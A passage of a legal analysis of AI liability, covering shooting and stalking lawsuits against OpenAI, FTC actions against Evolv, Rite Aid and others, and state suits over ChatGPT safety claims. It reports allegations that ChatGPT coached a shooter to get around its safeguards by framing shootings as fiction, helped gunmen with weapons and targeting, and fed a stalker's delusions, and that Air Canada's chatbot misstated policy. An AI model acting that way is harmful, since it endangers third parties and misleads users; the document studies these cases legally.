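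Moving the cases to British Columbia would probably help OpenAI in other ways. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and the province's wrongful-death statute mostly compensates families for financial loss, which may be very small when a child dies. Its Apology Act also stops a court from treating an apology as an admission of fault, so Altman's letter would be of little use to the plaintiffs there. Even if the cases stay in California, a judge could apply British Columbia's law to some issues.

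Canadian law on protecting strangers would not necessarily favour OpenAI. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to make the hosts of a private party liable when a drunk guest drove into another car. But it distinguished them from bars, which owe a duty to other road users, because bars can monitor how much their customers drink and they profit from serving alcohol. A company that sells access to a chatbot and monitors conversations for violence looks more like a bar than a party host, although alcohol affects driving far more predictably than a chatbot affects violent behaviour.

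The plaintiffs have won a dispute over the chat logs, which OpenAI wanted to keep secret. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs released on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She excluded conversations about weapons and explosives and gave the parties 14 days to discuss how to file those under seal. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but the RCMP had not asked for it and the province opposed it.

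The logs could affect whether OpenAI owed a duty. If ChatGPT only received violent messages, the plaintiffs need a duty to protect third parties like the one in *Tarasoff*. If it helped the shooter prepare, they can argue that OpenAI's product increased the danger. Mother Jones has reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. Corley wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

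### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI's stated policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". There are good reasons for a standard like this. Users who fear being reported may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have calmed them or directed them to help. A police visit can traumatise someone in a mental health crisis, and officers who receive thousands of weak leads may miss the serious ones. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that heavy regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

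A mistaken referral can also cause lasting harm. In 2021, Google reported a San Francisco father for child abuse images after he photographed his sick toddler's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

In a hypothetical example, a company's reviewers find 1,000 worrying accounts in a year, and ten of those users will later attack someone. If the company refers only the 50 most explicit cases to the police, it might identify four attackers and 46 harmless people. Lowering the threshold to refer all 1,000 would identify the other six attackers, but would also subject 944 more harmless people to police inquiries.

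Suppose the police stop three of those six attacks, each of which would have killed one person, and a death counts as a loss of $13 million. The lower threshold is then worthwhile if a needless inquiry does less than about $41,000 of harm on average. If attackers were ten times rarer among the worrying accounts, that figure would fall to about $4,100. The right threshold depends heavily on how often reviewers' worries prove correct, which a company can estimate only by following up on its cases.

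The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a strong answer to the argument about volume. They allege that trained investigators had already picked this case out from many false alarms and judged it credible. A company can follow its investigators' advice even if it sets a high threshold for its software.

They can also argue that the danger should not have to be imminent. In June 2025, the shooting was eight months away, so OpenAI may be right that the danger was not imminent. But a chatbot company can rarely tell when someone will act, and the police can at least visit the person or check whether she has guns. Poddar waited about two months, and the Supreme Court of California spoke of a "serious danger", not an imminent one.

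Privacy law may give companies a reason to wait. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts when certain providers may disclose users' messages, but allows them to tell the government about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A company covered by the Act could reasonably hesitate to report a vague threat. But Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding only whether to seal documents, but if other courts agree, this argument for a high reporting threshold will be much weaker.

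A company could also protect the public without giving anyone's name to the police. After banning a dangerous user, it could look for new accounts with the same payment details or device. Van Rootselaar's second account suggests that a ban achieves little without this check.

### Florida State University

The lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University raise the harder problem of a danger that a company may never have noticed. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people there and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS.

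Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court in May 2026. In her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs and explained how to use them, including minutes before the attack. She argues that Ikner's conversations, taken together, would have shown any thinking person that he planned to hurt people, but that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" and alerted nobody. According to prosecutors, ChatGPT also advised him on where and when he would find the most victims (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

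OpenAI has moved to dismiss Joshi's suit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is strong against a pure failure-to-warn claim. Unlike the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, Joshi does not allege, in the part of her complaint about the attack, that a human reviewer knew about the gunman and ignored him. She would need a court to hold that OpenAI should have built a system that recognised the pattern and passed it to a person.

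Her claim that ChatGPT gave a gunman practical help seems more promising, because it concerns OpenAI's own product. OpenAI may answer that facts about guns are widely available and that each question looked innocent by itself. It has apparently also raised a free speech defense, since the widow told the court in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*), and Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI. Neither the suits nor the investigation has yet produced a finding that the company was at fault.

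### When the victim warns the company

*Doe v. OpenAI* (2026) is closer to *Tarasoff* on its alleged facts than either of the shooting cases. The plaintiff, an anonymous woman in California, says her stalker's use of ChatGPT fed his delusions and helped him plan violence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI's system deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. She says the account they reviewed included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting.

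Doe says she also sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. She alleges that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the man's account or follow up with her. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies for bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe's allegations about OpenAI remain unproven.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI cannot rely on *Thompson*, because Doe had identified herself. Contacting her would also have been much less intrusive than calling the police about a stranger. She may have an argument from undertaking if OpenAI's reply led her to think it was dealing with the problem, and she therefore did less to protect herself.

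The allegation that OpenAI restored the user's account may be the most damaging. A company that fails to notice a dangerous user can say that it did nothing to increase the danger, but giving him back a tool it had taken away is an act, so a court could apply the ordinary duty of care. OpenAI might reply that the flag looked like a false alarm, as many flags are, and that never reversing bans would be unfair to innocent users. To make that argument, it would need a record of what the reviewer read and why they restored the account.

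### Is it safer not to look?

In several of these cases, the plaintiffs' best evidence comes from the company's own monitoring. The Raines count 377 flagged messages. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father whose son died by suicide alleges that Google flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it. A company that did not monitor would have no such record, and Lior recognises that a broad duty might encourage companies to stop monitoring. Lior nevertheless expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that the danger is well known.

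Monitoring seems to increase the risk of liability in claims by third parties. Without a special relationship, a company probably has no duty to search for dangerous users, but a court is more likely to find a duty when the company actually knew of the threat. In claims about the company's own product, however, a plaintiff can argue that a chatbot without monitoring is carelessly designed. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held a tug owner liable when its crews missed storm warnings because the tugs had no working radios.

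Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1996, after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Section 230 removed much of the liability that came from moderating, but it does not always protect a company that knew about a danger and failed to warn. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (Ninth Circuit, 2016), a woman alleged that a modelling website knew two men were using it to find rape victims. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, but did not decide whether the website had a duty to warn her.

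A statute can require companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. U.S. federal law does this for child sexual abuse images. In 2023, Apple made 267 reports and Facebook about 17.8 million, largely because Apple scans far less. The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but imposes no general duty to monitor. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

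Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants laws that require companies to report violent threats, so that the decision is not left to people who profit from the product. Such a law would need to protect companies that look for threats and make a reasonable mistake, or it would give them another reason not to look. Until legislators act, a company is probably in the worst position if it flags dangerous users but assigns nobody to respond, because it then has knowledge that may create a duty to act and no evidence that it took care.

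## When does the FTC treat a setting, or a claim about it, as unlawful?

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, lets the Federal Trade Commission act against a company before anyone has been hurt. The agency's two most useful cases on settings involve systems that screen for dangerous people or objects. Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, allegedly advertised a combination of security and speed that no setting could deliver. Rite Aid allegedly sent staff after innocent customers because it never checked how often its face-matching software was wrong. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

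### Deception and the evidence behind a claim

Under the FTC's test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do (FTC, 2016). The test comes from a letter that the FTC sent to Congress in 1983, according to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*. The agency need not prove that consumers were actually injured (Fair, 2019).

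A claim can also be deceptive because the company lacked evidence for it. Under the substantiation rule, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises a guess that its filter catches 95% of dangerous messages breaks the rule even if a later test confirms the figure.

The amount of evidence the FTC requires for a claim depends on factors listed in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, including the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, and the cost of testing the claim. A false claim about a self-harm filter could lead to a death, and testing the filter on sample messages is fairly cheap, so both factors favor requiring good evidence. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must have the tests it describes.

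The evidence for a claim about a filter also has to match the setting. Suppose a vendor finds that its strictest level catches 95% of dangerous messages and stops 8% of harmless ones, while its default level catches 70% and stops 1%. It then advertises a filter that "catches 95% of dangerous messages, with a false alarm rate as low as 1%". Each figure is accurate for one of the levels, but no customer can get both at once. The FTC's case against Evolv was largely about this kind of claim.

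### Evolv's scanners

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields and software to distinguish weapons from other things people carry. Customers can adjust its sensitivity. When the FTC sued in November 2024, more than 800 schools had the scanners, and schools made up half of Evolv's business. Evolv had told customers that visitors could walk through without emptying their pockets, and that the scanner would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

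In October 2022, a student took a seven-inch knife into a school in Utica, New York, reportedly through an Evolv scanner, and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, double the previous rate according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. The district later cancelled its contract, NBC Chicago reported.

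In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives. It told customers that the scanner would still miss some knives, that false alarms would rise, and that they might need extra staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that a school following this advice would end up with something much like a metal detector, which costs less.

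*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv's scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and that at higher sensitivity false alarms removed much of its advantage over older equipment. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, quotes the complaint as accusing Evolv of implying that customers could avoid the trade-off between tight security and "a seamless experience" for visitors.

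The FTC did not argue that either setting was unlawful. A company may sell a scanner that misses knives, or one that stops half the students, if buyers know what they are getting. Evolv's interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, said that the inquiry concerned past marketing language and that the agency had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". The order does leave the scanner on the market, but an allegation that it failed to detect guns reliably at ordinary settings surely challenges its effectiveness to some extent.

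The FTC's second charge concerned Evolv's promotion of a study by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". The agency alleged that Evolv had helped design the study, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. Keller (2025), in *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*, reports that a 2021 test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, detected knives only 58% of the time, and that Evolv published a 25-page version of a 52-page report. Truth in Advertising quotes an excerpt stating that the scanner could not detect every knife at the sensitivity level the testers observed, and recommending full transparency with potential customers.

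That recommendation hurts Evolv because it makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance. The FTC does not need to prove that a company knew its claim was false, but private plaintiffs suing over the same claim may have to. Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS' new weapons detectors* (2023) reports that the stabbed student sued Evolv, alleging that it had misrepresented the scanner and was responsible for his injuries. He faces a causation problem that the FTC did not have. If the school would have bought the scanner anyway, or would have run it at the same sensitivity, more accurate marketing might not have prevented the stabbing.

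### What satisfied customers show

Many schools stayed with Evolv after the settlement. Cera and Koppelman interviewed several security directors who praised the scanners, though an investment fund linked to Cera and Koppelman's publication held Evolv shares at the time. One director, in Madera, California, said Evolv had been open with him about the limits of the lighter settings. He had also asked law enforcement professionals to walk through the scanners with every weapon they could think of.

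Cera and Koppelman also obtained figures from Dorchester County, Maryland. Over seven months, its scanners raised alarms in 33,515 of 145,460 scans, or about 23%. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, about one for every 272 alarms. Nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed. A school might still think the scanners worthwhile, since a bag search takes little time and a gun could kill many people.

These customers' satisfaction is evidence that the scanner is useful, but it is weak evidence about whether the advertising was accurate, because buyers who test a product learn its limits themselves. The settlement's terms seem to reflect this. They let some schools cancel their contracts, but exclude those that ran a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Evolv estimated that the eligible schools accounted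 for about 4% of its recurring revenue.

### The Evolv order and the two commissioners

A federal magistrate judge signed the order on December 5, 2024. FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms. Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations. It may not make claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labour costs, test results or its use of AI unless they are non-misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The rule also covers implied claims, including any that a product's name conveys.

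Evolv also had to email the eligible schools, which then had 60 days to cancel. Evolv paid no fine or refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency used here, allows injunctions but not orders to pay money.

All five commissioners approved the case, but they disagreed about letting schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objects that the contracts gave schools no right to cancel and that releasing them from future payments amounts to a refund, which *AMG* forbids. She compares this release to an injunction that lets a car buyer out of an extended warranty because the dealer misled him. Ferguson thought the order was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts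 in the future. Full rescission would also have returned the money schools had already paid.

Ferguson's position seems better on these facts, since a company that keeps collecting on a contract it won by deception is arguably still benefiting from the deception. But no judge had to choose between the two positions, because Evolv had agreed to the term. Evolv settled a separate class action by investors for $15 million, according to Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*.

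### When one accuracy figure is not enough

In December 2024, the FTC charged IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, with claiming without adequate evidence that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. The FTC said that the company's algorithm was not among the top 100 in NIST's tests, and that its error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised, and the company settled the case.

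Ferguson supported that case but did not want the agency to decide what "bias" means. Equal error rates for every group are one possible definition, and he thought a company using a different one should have said so. Similarly, a chatbot company that advertises a "safe" filter should say whether it means few misses, few false alarms or something else, because the FTC may ask for evidence of whatever a reasonable customer would take the word to mean.

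Workado sold a tool to detect AI-written text and advertised 98% accuracy. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing, barely better than chance. The underlying model had been trained on academic writing, but the company marketed the tool for much wider use. Workado agreed to an order that requires evidence for such claims.

Safety filters can have the same problem. A company that tests its self-harm filter only on single messages in English has no basis for claiming the same accuracy in Polish, or in a conversation that lasts for hours.

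### Unfairness and its resemblance to negligence

A company that says nothing about its settings can still violate Section 5 if its conduct is unfair. Conduct is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The test resembles the Hand formula but differs from an ordinary negligence claim in ways that matter for threshold choices.

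| | Negligence | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | The plaintiff has already suffered it | Likely injury is enough |
| Size of the harm | Any harm the law compensates | Substantial, though small harms to many people can add up |
| The victim's choices | Carelessness usually reduces the award | No violation if consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm |
| What weighs against the harm | Mostly the defendant's burden | Benefits to consumers or competition, and the costs of a remedy |

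The last row is consistent with Perry's view that negligence law should count the harm that precautions do to other people. If a stricter filter would turn away users who need help, the FTC has to weigh their loss too. A deployer could therefore defend a loose setting more easily under Section 5 than in a court that counted only the company's own costs.

In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (Third Circuit, 2015), hackers had broken into a hotel company's systems three times. The court let the FTC's unfairness claim proceed and described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that considers the probability and size of the harm and the cost of stronger security. It was reviewing a refusal to dismiss the case, so it did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair.

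*LabMD v. FTC* (Eleventh Circuit, 2018) arose after an employee of a medical laboratory installed file-sharing software that exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients. The court traced the FTC's theory to the common law of negligence and assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be unfair. It still threw out the FTC's order, which required LabMD to run a reasonable security programme but didn't specify what the company had to do. An order requiring a deployer to choose "reasonable thresholds" would presumably fail for the same reason.

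### Rite Aid's face matching

From about 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores. Cameras compared each customer's face with a database of at least tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of theft or other misconduct. The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid chose the threshold for alerting staff in consultation with its vendors.

The alerts generally left out the software's confidence score, so employees could not tell a match that had barely passed the threshold from a near-certain one. Staff saw the two photographs and an instruction, which for most people in the database was to approach the customer, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid told staff to act only if they believed the match was correct, but this human review lacked the most useful piece of information, the score the company had withheld. The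 FTC also alleged that Rite Aid's training materials said little or nothing about false matches.

Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though Rite Aid had no proper system for recording them. One photograph set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. The software matched a Black woman to a photograph that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and employees called the police before noticing the mistake. CBS News reported that an employee searched an 11-year-old girl after another false match.

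Rite Aid had not tested the software before using it. Its first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and according to the FTC, Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested the software. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

The FTC objected that Rite Aid did not know how well its threshold worked and ignored signs that it worked badly, though the agency's main list of failures does not include the threshold itself. One sign was that low-scoring alerts were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas, but the company did not change its policies. A higher threshold would have removed many of those alerts but also missed some real matches.

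Other precautions would have taken almost no effort. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added a photograph that produced more than 1,000 alerts over the next several months, nearly 5% of the system's total for that period. Of these, 99% came from the Los Angeles area. Rite Aid could have prevented these alerts by deleting that one photograph, with little risk of missing a thief.

The case also fits the rest of the unfairness test fairly well. Customers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid had told its staff to keep secret. Injury is more debatable, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. But the agency also alleged searches, calls to the police, and customers who had to leave without their medicines. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a pilot programme that it had run in a limited number of stores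 and stopped more than three years earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023).

### What Rite Aid would have to do next time

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid, like Evolv, paid nothing. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had taken away one of the agency's best tools for recovering money. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also sets conditions for any later system that uses biometric information, such as faces or voices, for security. These conditions are much more specific than those in the *LabMD* order.

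| What the FTC alleged | What the order requires of a future system |
|---|---|
| No accuracy testing | Tests before launch and every year, in realistic conditions, with error rates compared across demographic groups |
| Poor photographs | Written quality standards, and a monthly review to remove images linked to two or more wrong results |
| No tracking of false matches | A record for each result of any finding that it was wrong and of what staff did |
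| Inadequate training | Yearly training on judging results, including the tendency to trust a machine too much |
| Secrecy | Notice to people whom the company enrols or acts against, with an investigation of complaints |

The monitoring rules bar Rite Aid from using a system unless the company has reliable scientific evidence that the results "are likely to be accurate", but they set no threshold or maximum error rate. This may be a strict test, because software that rarely flags the wrong person can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 people visit a store, 20 of them are in the database, and the software recognises 18 of those 20. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will also produce about 100 false alerts, so only about 15% of its alerts will be right.

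If "likely to be accurate" applies to each alert, such a system would fail, and Rite Aid would need a much higher threshold or a smaller database. This reading seems sensible when an alert can lead to a public accusation, but it would make less sense for a school scanner, where a false alarm usually means a quick look in a bag.

The FTC will probably never apply the phrase to Rite Aid, because the company closed its last stores in October 2025.

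### How much law is in a consent order?

If a company breaks its consent order, a court can impose civil penalties or hold it in contempt, depending on the kind of order. The order has little formal force for everyone else. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, which is well short of proof. Neither Evolv nor Rite Aid admitted the allegations.

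The FTC Act also treats consent orders differently from other FTC decisions. The agency can sometimes seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the FTC found unlawful in an earlier case against someone else, but not if that case ended in a consent order. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit also thought that consent orders were of little help in determining what Section 5 requires. It gave more weight to the FTC's complaints, which at least describe the conduct the agency considers unlawful.

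Lawyers still read these orders closely, because they show what the agency is likely to ask for. A plaintiff in a negligence case might also use the Rite Aid complaint to argue that after December 2023 any retailer should have known about the danger of false matches. She would still have to prove that the retailer was careless, and a judge might exclude the complaint because its allegations are unproven.

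### The change in FTC policy

The FTC can also withdraw an order. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to ensure that they did not rest on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of the agency's final orders and consent decrees, to change or set aside any that imposed such a burden.

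The first AI order the FTC set aside was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the tool invented specific details the user had not supplied, and that some subscribers had generated very large numbers of reviews. Three commissioners voted for the case, reasoning that the feature had little use except to write fake reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency set the order aside, finding that the facts alleged in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5.

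Ferguson argues that the law should punish people who deceive consumers, and that a tool with lawful uses does not become illegal because some customers might misuse it. A company that helps small businesses draft text cannot easily tell which drafts are honest. On this view, an order against Rytr makes other developers remove useful features out of caution, while the people posting fake reviews switch to another tool.

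Critics reply that the developer is often the only party that can see the pattern. One fake review looks like any other, but a developer can notice an account that generates thousands of them and could easily limit it. If the FTC can act only against the people who post the reviews, it has to find them one by one. The critics also worry that companies will take consent orders less seriously if a new administration might cancel them.

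The critics are more persuasive when a company has clear evidence of misuse and doesn't adopt a cheap safeguard, since that is close to ordinary negligence. Ferguson's objection is stronger when the agency has shown only that misuse is possible. The Rytr case fell between the two, and the FTC might have kept more support for its order if it had required limits on suspicious accounts instead of banning the feature.

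The votes in the earlier cases suggest which theories are likely to last. Both Republican commissioners supported the charges against Evolv, and the FTC brought the Workado case after Ferguson became chairman. Rite Aid is less secure because the FTC approved it 3–0 when all its commissioners were Democrats. The theory that failing to test a system is unfair may survive when a company uses the system against its own customers, as Rite Aid did, but it looks much weaker against a developer whose customers choose the settings.

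The FTC's 2026 cases fit this pattern. They include Growth Cave, which sold online business opportunities; Air AI, which marketed software that was supposed to take over sales calls; and Cox Media, which promoted an advertising service that it said could use AI to draw on conversations picked up by people's devices. These cases are mostly about what companies promised their customers, and deployers can learn little from them about how strict a filter must be.

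Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, may be a harder case for the agency. In January 2025, just before the change of administration, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department over alleged risks to young users. Ferguson objected, partly on First Amendment grounds. But in September 2025, under his chairmanship, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Snap, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. No enforcement case over a companion chatbot's safety claims appears to have followed by early December 2026.

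The companies' answers could still lead to a case, even under the narrower approach. If a company's own tests showed that its self-harm safeguards often failed in long conversations, but the company kept telling parents the chatbot was safe for teenagers, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case without having to decide where the threshold should have been.

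## When do safety statements mislead customers and the public under state law?

State attorneys general sued over chatbots while the FTC was still studying them. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly for describing ChatGPT as safe when it allegedly was not. Florida had sued in June, and California followed in November with a suit about how OpenAI tests its models. No court appears to have ruled on the merits by early December 2026, so the states' claims remain allegations except where OpenAI has admitted the facts.

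### How state statutes differ from the FTC Act

Every state has a consumer-protection statute that bans deceptive practices, and many borrow the language of Section 5. The biggest difference for a company is that most state attorneys general can obtain a penalty for a first deceptive statement, while the FTC usually cannot. California allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and Florida and Arkansas allow up to $10,000.

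The total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set only $1,250 per violation but counted about 275,000 violations, and the appeal court removed only some of them. A misleading sentence on a chatbot's sign-up page could reach far more than 275,000 people.

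Customers can also sue under most state statutes, with restrictions that vary by state. In California, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can usually get only a refund and an order stopping the practice. Florida's statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so a bereaved family there must sue under another law.

Organisations may also be able to sue. In November 2026, four non-profits asked a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's main consumer statute and cites AI agents that broke into outside systems. The non-profits' best route into court is probably *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet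 the statute's lost-money requirement by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice.

An attorney general rarely has to prove intent to deceive. Arkansas is a partial exception because its ban on false claims about a product's qualities covers only claims the seller knowingly makes. In Florida, a company can violate the law without knowing its conduct was deceptive, but it faces a penalty only if it knew or should have known.

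### The states' suits against OpenAI

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that they share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made safety claims it could not support.

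| What OpenAI allegedly claimed or implied | What the states say contradicts it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is suitable for users of 12 or 13 and over | It has promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and some guardrails are easy to get around |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable | It has given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and encouraged delusions |
| OpenAI tests its products adequately for safety | It hurried from one release to the next, despite warnings from whistleblowers |
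| OpenAI would devote more of its computing power to safety research | It did not keep the pledge |

Arkansas is suing OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices statute and a law protecting the online privacy of children and teenagers, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). Under the privacy law, the state accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper age checks. Arkansas Attorney General Tim Griffin said that OpenAI told people ChatGPT was safe but "knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations". The deceptive-practices statute requires such knowledge. Nebraska's suit also relies on a law on designing online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

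Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, refunds and damages. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban self-improving models until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. Penalties and refunds follow naturally from a finding that OpenAI misled people. The limits on testing and self-improving models go much further, and a judge could reasonably ask how halting research would correct a misleading statement about ChatGPT.

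OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections on suicide and sexual content. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all predate that version, though the watchdog Common Sense Media says some of its protections do not work as intended. The new version could weaken the case for a court order governing OpenAI's future conduct, but it does not undo any past violations.

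A harder problem for the states is that individual tragedies do not prove a general claim of safety false. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have some terrible conversations even if its filters are good. OpenAI's test results would be better evidence, and the states can ask for them in discovery. The states may never need to prove their claims at trial. The Associated Press reports that in August Meta settled similar claims by nearly every state for $18 billion.

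Florida's suit covers more kinds of law. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and claims under the state's deceptive-practices statute (PPC Land, 2026). Florida is suing Sam Altman personally as well as five OpenAI companies. It wants penalties, damages and an order that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC. The complaint draws largely on news articles and other public reports (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the state will need better evidence from discovery. In September, the state also asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case runs.

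### Negligent misrepresentation

A misled customer can sometimes sue without relying on a consumer statute. Under the usual American rule on negligent misrepresentation, a business is liable if it carelessly gives false information to guide others in a transaction and they lose money by justifiably relying on it. A related rule, section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, covers physical injury, including injury to third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be put in danger. A company's belief in its own statement is no defence if a careful company would have checked it.

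*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applied the Canadian law of negligent misrepresentation to a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

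Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

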